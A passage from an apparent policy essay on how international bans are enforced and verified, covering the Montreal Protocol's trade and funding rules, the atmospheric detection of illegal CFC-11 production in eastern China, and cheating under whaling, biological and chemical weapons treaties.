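It is less clear that the calculation moved them. A 2012 post on Roger Pielke's blog disputes Sunstein's claim that cost-benefit analysis made Reagan a champion of the treaty, and Sunstein's own chronology partly supports that doubt. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging Reagan to endorse the "original position" of the United States, which included the virtual elimination of the gases. The American position therefore predated the study, though the study helped its defenders keep it. If Reagan had abandoned it, he would also have had to explain himself to an almost unanimous Senate and to a public that associated ozone loss with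 skin cancer.

Other governments could draw different conclusions from the same science. Britain had exports to lose. Skin cancer from ultraviolet light mainly threatens people with light skin, so many developing countries had less to gain, and they needed cheap refrigeration more. American self-interest explains why the treaty had a powerful sponsor, but countries with weaker reasons to join did so largely because of the rules the negotiators wrote.

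### What the treaty requires

The Protocol limits production and consumption, which governments can count more easily than leaks from millions of refrigerators. In the British government's edition of the treaty (1990), consumption means production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 therefore consumes 90, even if some of that is still in a warehouse. The treaty needs both limits because, under a production limit alone, a country could import whatever its own factories stopped making. A producer could also keep its factories running for export if only consumption were limited.

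Each tonne counts in proportion to the damage it does to ozone. CFC-11, used mainly to blow foam, has a weight of 1, and CFC-113, a solvent used to clean electronics, has a weight of 0.8. The limit applies to the weighted total for all the CFCs in a group, so a country can make the cheapest cuts first. Countries often stopped using CFCs in aerosols before they stopped using them in refrigerators.

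The parties can change the rules in two ways. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. But for chemicals already on the list, the 1987 text lets a two-thirds majority of the parties tighten the schedule, if that majority accounts for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the listed chemicals. The new schedule then binds every party, including those that voted against it. In practice the parties have always reached consensus, but a state that blocks consensus knows it could be outvoted.

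Negotiators also included a clause that let a country count the output of plants already under construction, provided that its national plan had included them before 1987. This mainly helped the Soviet Union, which wanted to protect its five-year plan.

Developing countries were harder to persuade. They used few CFCs but expected to use many more, and India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of the gases. Under Article 5 of the treaty, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year could delay every step by ten years and increase its use in the meantime to meet basic domestic needs. Without some limit on that use, industrial countries might have spent billions on substitutes while the factories moved to Asia.

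India and China stayed out of the treaty in 1987 despite the grace period, and asked who would pay for the new technology. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries pay into. It covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, the extra expense of switching. If a factory needs a CFC-free production line that costs $2 million, and would otherwise have spent $1.5 million on a CFC line, the incremental cost is $500,000. The donors budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more as more countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

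The Fund still works mainly through individual factories and industries. According to Zawya's *UNIDO secures funding for 43 projects* (2026), UNIDO, a UN agency, secured $14 million at a single meeting for projects in 22 countries, including a plan to change the chemicals used by foam makers in Ecuador. UNIDO says some Brazilian firms are going beyond the work the Fund covers by converting whole product lines with their own money.

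### How trade rules changed the choice

Article 4 restricts trade with states outside the treaty. The current text of *Article 4*, published by the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that administers the treaty), required parties to stop importing the original CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1 January 1990 and to stop exporting to them from 1 January 1993. A state that stayed out therefore lost its customers and suppliers in member countries.

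The Ozone Secretariat's 1987 version was weaker on exports, since it forbade only developing-country parties to sell to non-parties. Industrial countries could keep selling to them, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those sales from their consumption. If the country in the example above exported its 30 tonnes to a non-party, it would count as consuming 120 tonnes instead of 90, and would have to use 30 tonnes less at home to compensate. In 1990 the parties replaced this penalty with a ban on exports to non-parties.

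The restrictions extend to some manufactured goods. Parties drew up a list of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stopped importing them from non-parties. They also considered restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was impractical, because customs officers cannot tell how a circuit board was cleaned by looking at it.

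A state that has not joined is exempt from the trade restrictions if it uses data to convince a meeting of the parties that it follows the same rules. This makes the restrictions easier to defend under trade law, because they depend on what a country does about CFCs. It also means that an outsider cannot avoid them by promising to comply later.

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. Punishing members that cheat is of little use if a state can avoid punishment by never joining, and the stricter a treaty is with its members, the more attractive it becomes to stay out. Trade restrictions on non-members counter this by making it costly not to join.

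Suppose joining the ozone treaty costs a country 5 to replace its CFCs, and staying out costs it 0.1 in lost trade for each country that has joined. We can ignore the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, because outsiders get it too and one small country's own cuts hardly affect it.

With 20 members, an outsider loses 2 in trade and saves 5, so it stays out. With 50 members, it loses 5, so the two choices are equal. With 51, it loses 5.1, so it does better by joining. Each new member then increases the trade loss for the countries still outside, and all of them have a reason to join. But a treaty with too few members can also shrink. With 40 members, a country that leaves saves 5 and loses only 3.9 in trade with the other 39, so the treaty will tend to fall apart. The same rule can therefore lead to nearly universal membership or to almost none, depending on whether enough countries join at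 the start.

The Protocol dealt with that risk by taking effect only after at least 11 states had ratified it and those states accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Early members could therefore be sure they would not be cutting alone. The consumption requirement mattered too because markets differ in size, which the example ignores. Losing access to the American market costs an exporter far more than losing access to Iceland's.

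Funding and better substitutes lower the tipping point. If a fund pays 2 of the 5 that joining costs, joining becomes worthwhile once more than 30 countries have joined. If better substitutes cut the cost to 1, that threshold falls to 10. Barrett makes a similar point about climate change in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. He says that to persuade India to give up coal, diplomats would have needed to offer it another source of energy, pay the difference in price, and have some way to punish a refusal.

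The example also leaves out the trade that a joining country must give up with those still outside, and this loss can make trade measures fail. Suppose that there are 200 countries and that each one, member or not, loses 0.1 for every trading partner it loses. An outsider facing 50 members would lose 5 by staying out, but by joining it would lose 5 plus another 14.9 in trade with the other 149 outsiders. Joining would now leave a country better off only once 125 countries were in. CFC producers mostly avoided this problem because nearly all production was in countries that joined early. Most outsiders therefore relied on members for CFCs, while members could do without CFCs from outsiders.

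A threat to cut off trade also has to be believable, and Barrett doubts that strong trade restrictions would always be credible or seem legitimate. Members of the ozone treaty had good reason to carry out their threat. A government that let in cheap CFCs from a non-party would undercut its own chemical companies, which were investing in substitutes, and undo the cuts it was paying for. A threat would be less convincing if the restrictions hurt the countries imposing them more than they helped.

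Nobody has measured how many countries joined because of Article 4. Almost every country joined, so the parties hardly had to apply it, and there is little evidence of its effect. South Korea is plausibly one of the countries it persuaded. It made CFCs, exported refrigerators and cars, and joined in 1992, shortly before the ban on listed products took effect. For China and India, which joined at about the same time, the Fund may have mattered as much as Article 4 or more.

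### Results, and a second ban

According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Nearly all of that decline is real, despite some illegal production of CFC-11 in the 2010s. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. According to the 2022 international scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The latest American estimate is that the Antarctic ozone hole will recover by the 2070s.

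The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. In 2025, peak ozone loss was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 2026). In 2026, the hole covered 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade (ABC Audio, 2026). Weather caused most of the difference, since a strong polar vortex keeps the air over Antarctica cold and isolated. The NASA researcher Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held as much ozone-depleting gas as in 2000.

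The phase-out also created a new problem, because many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year. That October, after seven years of talks, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases HFCs down to a low level rather than banning them completely. Industrial countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80% or 85% in the 2040s. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Full implementation would avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

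Because HFCs were a new group of chemicals, every state had to decide again whether to join. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The 22 that had not ratified it included Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine, but none of the largest HFC producers.

The quick response to this second round suggests that trade restrictions were one of several reasons for joining, at least after the institution had a record of success. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not begin until 2033, so most countries joined well before they would have lost any trade by staying out. They may have been looking ahead to the ban, since a new factory would be a poor investment if it soon lost its export market. But the Fund also makes most of its support for HFC cuts conditional on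 ratification, and manufacturers expected the large markets to move to other refrigerants anyway.

Paying for the cuts has become harder. In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali again and agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is 28% less than the record $965 million for 2024–2026, and $335 million of it is carried over, leaving only $360 million in new money. The treaty's technical panel estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's report on the negotiations (2026). The Secretariat nevertheless describes the package as adequate. The carry-over offers some support for that, since it shows that the Fund had not spent all its money, but the agreed total is little more than half of the lower estimate. If a lack of money slows conversions, it will strain the bargain that brought developing countries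 into the treaty.

The Protocol also does not control nitrous oxide, which damages ozone and comes largely from farming. In KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* (2026), campaigners list it and very short-lived chemicals among the emerging threats to the ozone layer. Governments would find it much harder to restrict fertiliser than a spray-can propellant.

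### Was it an easy case?

People who call ozone an exceptionally easy problem usually cite the small number of CFC producers and the ready substitutes. They are right about the producers. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of sales for a diversified firm such as DuPont. Governments could negotiate with these companies because they had other products to sell. A company that made only CFCs would probably have fought regulation much harder.

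The objection overstates how ready the substitutes were. Aerosol makers had them in the 1970s, but when governments signed the treaty in 1987, no factory was producing commercial quantities of a replacement for the CFC in household refrigerators. Chemists already knew of the leading candidate, HFC-134a, but it was expensive to make, needed years of toxicity tests, and did not work with the lubricants in existing compressors.

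Companies invested in such substitutes when they expected regulation. DuPont began looking for them in the 1970s, when controls seemed likely, and wound the work down around 1980, when controls seemed unlikely. In 1986, as negotiations resumed, it said it could have substitutes in about five years if the market justified them. Four months after the treaty was signed, the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent derived partly from citrus fruit could replace much of the CFC-113 used to clean circuit boards. Rival producers pooled their toxicity tests, and the first commercial HFC-134a plants opened around 1990. Costs were lower than the already modest forecast. The same firms and much of the same chemistry had been available in 1980, so the main change since then was the prospect of a law.

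Regulation sped up work on CFC substitutes, but those chemicals were already known, and a ban on another technology may come when there are no known substitutes. European officials suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes before the US government asked for deep cuts. If they were right, progress on substitutes also encouraged regulation. The change was easier because substitutes could do the same job as CFCs, so households still had refrigerators and hardly noticed that the gas inside was different.

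The main governments did not find the agreement easy either. Negotiators spent years in deadlock, European officials accused Washington of scaremongering, and everyone had to decide before the cause of the ozone hole was certain. But the United States, the most powerful country, expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, and that advantage is the hardest to reproduce elsewhere. The negotiators of another ban can copy the trade restrictions, the grace period and the Fund, and they can give companies a reason to look for substitutes, but they cannot create that expectation through a treaty.

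How much this limits the precedent depends on whether countries' interests or the treaty's rules mattered more. Sunstein puts more weight on interests. The United States, which led the way on ozone, rejected the Kyoto Protocol because prominent studies suggested that it would cost Americans more than it gave them. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, gives more credit to the ozone treaty's credible sanctions and clear goal. Kyoto had no trade restrictions to make staying out expensive. Because it lacked both favourable interests and strong rules, comparing the two treaties cannot show which mattered more. A better test would be a ban that the leading power did not want at first but joined because staying out had become too costly. Britain, China and India are the closest examples in the ozone treaty. They were important and reluctant, but none could have held out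 for long against the United States and the rest of the market.

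## How the atmosphere revealed illegal CFC production

The critic's second premise is that the other members of a ban will not detect cheating in time. The best-documented violation of the Montreal Protocol partly supports this premise. After the treaty had ended nearly all legal production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, factories secretly made large quantities of it, while official reports showed almost no production. Scientists discovered the violation from air samples, but it took them about five years.

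Countries in the treaty must report all production each year, even for permitted uses. Their reports of CFC-11 production added up to 400 tonnes for 2010, when the worldwide ban took full effect, and rounded to zero for 2013. At the peak in the 1980s, the world made about 350,000 tonnes a year, according to a factsheet from NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, titled *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). A government can lie in its report, or report honestly and still be wrong because illegal factories hide from it too.

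Even if every production report had been accurate, CFC-11 would still have entered the air, because old insulating foam leaks it. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) uses an estimate that existing products held 1.42 million tonnes in 2008, a stock scientists call the bank. If 3.5% of the bank leaks in a year, about 50,000 tonnes enter the air. Emissions of that size were therefore not a sign of illegal production, but they should have fallen gradually as the bank shrank. Instead, they rose after 2012.

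### From concentration to emissions

Two networks measure CFC-11 around the world. NOAA's staff and partners fill pairs of flasks about once a week at 12 remote sites, from the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole, and NOAA analyses the air in Colorado. The Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), which NASA partly funds, has its own instruments and stations. The sites are far from industry so that the samples represent the air of a whole region of the globe rather than the nearest city.

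Turning these concentrations into emissions is a matter of bookkeeping. The stock of gas in the atmosphere grows by whatever people emit and shrinks by whatever sunlight destroys, so:

emissions = change in the stock + (stock ÷ lifetime)

The lifetime of CFC-11 is the average time the gas survives before ultraviolet light breaks it down in the stratosphere. If the lifetime is 57.5 years, one of the values Montzka and colleagues use, the atmosphere loses 1 ÷ 57.5 of its CFC-11, or 1.74%, each year. The measured decline was smaller, so new emissions must account for the difference.

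| Share of the atmospheric stock, per year | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured change | −0.85% | −0.4% |
| Amount destroyed | 1.74% | 1.74% |
| Emissions | 0.89% | 1.34% |

Emissions therefore grew by about half relative to the stock. The stock had shrunk by 6% or 7% over the same period, so emissions in tonnes rose by about 40% on this rough calculation. Montzka and colleagues use a fuller model that treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately, and they average over 2014–2016. They find a smaller increase, from 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, or 25% give or take 13 percentage points.

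The lifetime could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. A lifetime of 52 years would raise the share destroyed each year to 1.92% and both emissions figures by 0.18 points, but the difference between them would still be 0.45 points. Scientists can therefore be more confident about the rise in emissions than about their total size.

The violation was easy to overlook because the concentration of CFC-11 kept falling. It fell by 0.4% a year, whereas scientists had expected it to fall by 1.1%, according to NOAA.

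### Ruling out innocent explanations

A slower decline might also mean that the atmosphere was destroying less of the gas. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, and the winds that carry it there vary from year to year. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that alters winds worldwide, occurred in 2015–2016. Montzka and colleagues tested this explanation with three-dimensional models driven by recorded weather and concluded that atmospheric changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

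Those changes could not explain the rest. Most CFC-11 is emitted in the northern hemisphere, so northern air always contains slightly more of it, and after 2012 this difference grew by 50%. In the simulations, the difference grew only when emissions increased. The same winds also carry CFC-12 and CFC-113, which showed no comparable change.

Faster leaks from old foam, caused for instance by more demolition of old buildings, are an unlikely explanation for the rise in emissions. The share of the bank that leaks each year would have had to double within about a decade, from 3.5% to 7%. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues expected chemical plants to make only small amounts of CFC-11 by accident while producing other gases, and to capture most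 of it.

New production was the remaining explanation. It would have broken the treaty's rules even if the gas had been for a permitted use, because parties must report that production too, and none had done so.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The first clue to the source came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. In autumn, some of the air that reaches it has crossed eastern Asia and carries industrial gases such as HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Until 2012, samples with more HCFC-22 did not consistently have more CFC-11. From 2013 the two gases rose and fell together, which suggested that they came from the same part of the world. But Hawaii is too far from Asia for scientists to map the sources from there.

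Two stations much closer to China made it possible to map the emissions, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both measure often enough to register the short spikes in concentration when polluted air passes over. The CFC-11 spikes grew after 2013, and *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used them to find the source.

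The researchers used models that reconstruct the path of air from weather records. A scientist can release imaginary parcels of air at a station in the model and run the winds backwards to see where they came from. For Mauna Loa, Montzka's group later released 100,000 parcels for each sample and followed them back for up to 30 days. A single spike shows only that the source lay somewhere along the path, but because winds change, comparing paths from different days can narrow down the location. If air has extra CFC-11 whenever it has passed over Shandong province, but not when it has passed only over Korea, Shandong is the likelier source. With years of measurements, a computer can search for the pattern of emissions that best reproduces all the readings, a method known as inverse modelling.

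The pattern pointed to Shandong and the neighbouring province of Hebei. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in any other region with suitable long-term measurements, including the rest of eastern Asia.

Emissions were already falling when this study appeared in May 2019. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) combined the data from both networks and corrected for changes in the winds. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park, an atmospheric scientist in South Korea, repeated the regional analysis. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature’s 18 February 2021* (2021) gives the results of both studies.

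| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | Elevated years | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5 ± 1 |

Emissions were elevated through 2018 worldwide and through 2017 in eastern China. In 2019, world emissions were about 17,000 tonnes below their average for the elevated years, and eastern China's were 10,000 tonnes below theirs. Eastern China therefore accounts for about 60% of the decline, with an uncertainty of 30 percentage points either way.

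The fall came before the Covid-19 pandemic, so the pandemic's economic slump did not cause it. Montzka and colleagues think the likely cause was stricter enforcement after 2017 in China and elsewhere. Park's study suggests that production may have begun to fall before Montzka's team announced the discovery in May 2018, in which case publicity can't have been the whole explanation. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce CFC-12 alongside it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China had risen and then fallen, which implies that CFC-11 production declined during 2017 and 2018.

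### What the air samples could not show

Wind models can trace emissions to a province, but they can't identify the factory or show why anyone was still making the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, supplied much of that information within two months of the 2018 announcement. For *Blowing It* (2018), EIA researchers posed as buyers and talked to Chinese foam producers and traders. According to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers*, they contacted 25 companies and found that 18, across ten provinces, were using CFC-11. Sellers told EIA that most Chinese foam makers still used it because it was cheaper and made better foam.

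The companies were not a random sample, and a trader may exaggerate how common an illegal product is. But independent laboratories found CFC-11 in foam that the group obtained from some of the companies, as EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* reports. Chinese inspectors checked 19 foam companies and detected CFC-11 at only one. They found none at 12 and were still investigating the other six, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. They also uncovered two illegal producers, but the production they found in 2018 and 2019 was small compared with the emissions scientists had measured.

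Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, by members of Rigby's team, offers a possible reason for the timing. The first substitutes for CFCs in foam were HCFCs, which damage ozone less, but the treaty is phasing them out too. Restrictions on their supply began in 2013, and some foam makers may have gone back to CFC-11 to avoid paying for the next generation of substitutes. If so, the restrictions on HCFCs helped create demand for illegal CFC-11.

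Nobody knows how much CFC-11 the factories made. Most of the gas stays in the foam, so emissions account for only a fraction of production. Suppose a quarter of the gas escapes during manufacture and foam-blowing. An extra 20,000 tonnes of emissions would then imply 80,000 tonnes of production, with 60,000 still in the walls of new buildings. The actual share that escapes is uncertain. So are the excess emissions, because nobody knows exactly how fast emissions would have fallen without the illegal production. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018.

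By the start of 2020, this production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank. Measurements from the Korean and Japanese stations can account for only part of that, since the estimate for eastern China is about 75,000 tonnes and at most 112,000. If the true total is near the top of the global range, most of the illegal gas is in products outside the region the stations cover.

No one ever located the rest of the illegal production. Tracing emissions to Shandong depended on the luck of having two monitoring stations downwind. According to Dialogue Earth, the source would have remained a mystery if it had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, or in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. A government that wanted to break the ban could use a map of the stations to choose a site that would be hard to trace, although the global networks would still detect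 the emissions.

Detection was also slow. Emissions rose in 2013, the announcement came in 2018 and researchers identified the provinces in 2019. Part of the delay was unavoidable. Changes in the winds alone can shift the yearly rate of decline by about 0.2 percentage points, and the violation shifted it by only about 0.45, so one or two unusual years would have proved little. In 2016, Montzka's group was still asking in conference talks whether the uneven decline was a setback for the ozone layer or an effect of the winds.

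Detection after five years was soon enough for the ozone layer, because damage to it builds up slowly. Montzka and colleagues expect the illegal CFC-11 to add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere, if the production has really stopped. In *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2019) calculated that ten years of illegal production would delay the hole's disappearance by a few years. If emissions had stayed at 67,000 tonnes a year indefinitely, the delay would have been well over a decade. Detection after five years would be almost useless for a ban whose violators could reach their goal within a year.

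### Leaks that the treaty permits

Production that the treaty allows may damage the ozone layer more than illegal production does. The treaty still lets chemical companies make ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, raw materials that they convert into plastics, nonstick coatings, CFC substitutes and other products. Negotiators exempted this use because they believed only about 0.5% of the material escaped. The assumption seemed reasonable, since companies lose money when their raw material leaks.

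*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) estimates that 3.6% of feedstock production typically leaks into the air. That is 36,000 tonnes per million produced, compared with the 5,000 that negotiators had expected. They had also expected feedstock production to decline, but it has grown. If leakage stays at this rate and nobody takes further measures, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years late, with a range of six to eleven.

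Winn (2026), in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*, gives the dates behind that figure. The ozone layer would return to its 1980 level in 2073 at the present rate of leakage, in 2066 if only 0.5% leaked, and in 2065 if nothing did. These projections run to the end of the century and assume that the use of feedstocks will keep growing as it has recently. Companies could change that by switching to alternatives. Susan Solomon, an MIT chemist who helped to explain the ozone hole in the 1980s and co-wrote the study, expects the industry to find them if the parties press it to.

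The comparison with the illegal CFC-11 is rough because the two studies measure recovery in different places. Still, a permitted use could delay recovery by more than the best-known violation did.

Permitted production also makes cheating harder to identify. A rise in emissions of a feedstock chemical might come from an illegal factory, or from a legal one that was careless or failed to report. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, a study of the plants that make HFCs, points out that nobody can judge an unexpected emission without working out what the permitted sources release.

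The same difficulty affects HFC-23, which forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. In 2020 a team led by the atmospheric scientist Kieran Stanley estimated that emissions had reached about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest on record, although China and India had reported large cuts. Either factories had destroyed less of the gas than governments claimed, or somebody was making HCFC-22 without reporting it. During the parties' November 2026 meeting, KT Press reported concerns that declared HFC-23 emissions still did not match atmospheric estimates.

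### Why this violation was detectable

CFC-11 has no natural source, so an unexplained rise in emissions has to come from human activity. It also stays in the air for about half a century. A factory could hide its production by closing before an inspection, but the gas it had released would still be in the atmosphere, and every further tonne would make the total easier to measure.

The scientists did not need access to the factories because wind carried the gas from China to monitoring stations in South Korea, Japan and Hawaii. Even if China had refused to admit inspectors, other countries could still have sampled the air over their own territory. Two networks with different instruments and separate calibrations obtained the same result, which made it hard to dismiss as a mistake or a political accusation.

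The ban's success also made the illegal production easier to detect. Reported production was almost zero, so an extra 13,000 tonnes a year stood out. In the 1980s, when companies lawfully made hundreds of thousands of tonnes, an increase of that size would have been within the margin of error. A complete ban is easier to verify in this respect than a limit, since nobody has to separate illegal production from a much larger legal amount. A treaty loses much of this advantage when it leaves a large lawful industry in place, as the cases of feedstocks and HFC-23 show.

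Scientists began measuring CFC-11 regularly in the 1970s, before the Montreal Protocol existed, and national agencies pay for much of the monitoring. Most other bans have no comparable network and no gas for one to measure. Training an AI model, for example, releases no chemical that would identify it from another country. Weapons treaties have therefore had to rely mainly on government declarations and inspections.

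## What declarations and inspections caught and missed

The simplest way to monitor a treaty is to ask each government for a report, but whaling shows how false those reports can be when nobody checks them. From 1946 the whaling nations limited their catches through an international commission, and each country counted its own catch. Soviet factory ships spent months at a time in the Antarctic with only Soviet inspectors on board. Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, these fleets killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere and reported about 2,700. Across all species and oceans, Soviet fleets left nearly 180,000 whales out of their reports.

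Around 1960, biologists noticed that humpbacks were disappearing from the coasts of Australia and New Zealand, but they could not explain why. Most of the cheating ended after 1972, when whaling countries began putting observers on one another's ships. Outsiders learned the scale of the cheating only in 1993, when Alexei Yablokov, a biologist who advised President Yeltsin, disclosed that the Soviet fleets' true records differed from the figures Moscow had submitted. The critic's second premise, that other members will not detect cheating in time, was correct about whaling for about 45 years.

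### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires even less than the whaling rules did. Its members promise not to develop, make or keep germs and toxins that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They do not have to declare their laboratories, and nobody has the right to inspect them. A member that suspects another of breaking the rules can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Members are not legally required to send these reports, and for decades fewer than half did so in a typical year.

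The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its germ-weapons programme. In the mid-1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that made real vaccines and medicines as well as weapons. Biopreparat eventually employed about 30,000 people. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a single wartime production run.

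In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them without a right to visit the city, and some eminent American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. A team of outside researchers was able to interview the victims' families only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team found that, on the same day, most victims had been in a narrow strip of the city directly downwind of the laboratory.

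By then the programme was no longer secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain in October 1989 and described it in detail. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, and that same year Yeltsin admitted the work had continued in violation of the treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) says the programme went undetected because the treaty lacked verification and relied too much on self-reporting.

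From 1995 governments tried to fix this by negotiating a protocol that would have required members to declare their most relevant facilities, and would have set up an organisation to visit some of them at random and investigate complaints. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the visits would be too weak to catch a cheat yet intrusive enough to expose companies' trade secrets and the country's defences against germ attacks. Six weeks later the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and copied a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. Officials called this work defensive and therefore legal, but inspectors might have found it hard to tell whether it was defensive.

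Talks resumed under a working group set up in 2022, whose seven topics include compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, says that by 18 August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed 90.6% of the text of a final report. The talks were further from success than that figure suggests, because every member has a veto and nobody is bound by the agreed parts if the whole report fails. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures in the passages on verification. Much of the drafting that week concerned two other bodies, for scientific advice and technical cooperation. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the session ended with only a brief procedural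 report, with one more week of talks scheduled for December. Even a complete agreement would only go to a conference of the members in 2027, so inspections were still a long way off.

CBW Events argues that the convention, though criticized as weak, had a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. That may be right, though many armies also doubted that germs would make useful weapons. Either way, the convention discouraged some states from wanting the weapons but gave no one a way to find the states that still wanted them.

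### Chemical weapons, declared and undeclared

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger means of verification. Members declare their chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to count the weapons, watch their destruction and make routine visits to civilian plants. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. The United States destroyed the last of this declared stockpile in July 2023.

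In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared, but this did not rule out undeclared weapons. Six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed and Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied any involvement. Syria's declaration was also incomplete. An army needs many tonnes of nerve agent, but an assassin needs only a tiny amount, which a small laboratory can make. The OPCW's routine inspections are therefore far more likely to detect preparations for chemical warfare than for an assassination.

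Any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused country cannot refuse. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused country may cover sensitive equipment, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them into the site. That is enough time to empty a laboratory, but hardly enough to remove all trace of a factory.

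No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The target might demand one in return, and an inspection that found nothing would make a guilty country look innocent. Governments may also want to protect their intelligence sources. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) mentions work by Carnegie and Carson on a related dilemma, in which disclosing evidence of cheating can make later cheating harder to detect. The right to inspect anywhere may still deter some cheats, but after nearly thirty years without a request, a government planning to cheat has little reason to expect one.

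### How Iraq hid a nuclear programme

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. Most of the burden of inspection therefore falls on countries without the bomb, and some resented this. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, according to Vaynman and Volpe in *Dual Use Deception*. But they also saw that inspections would show the Soviets that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving them less reason to attack.

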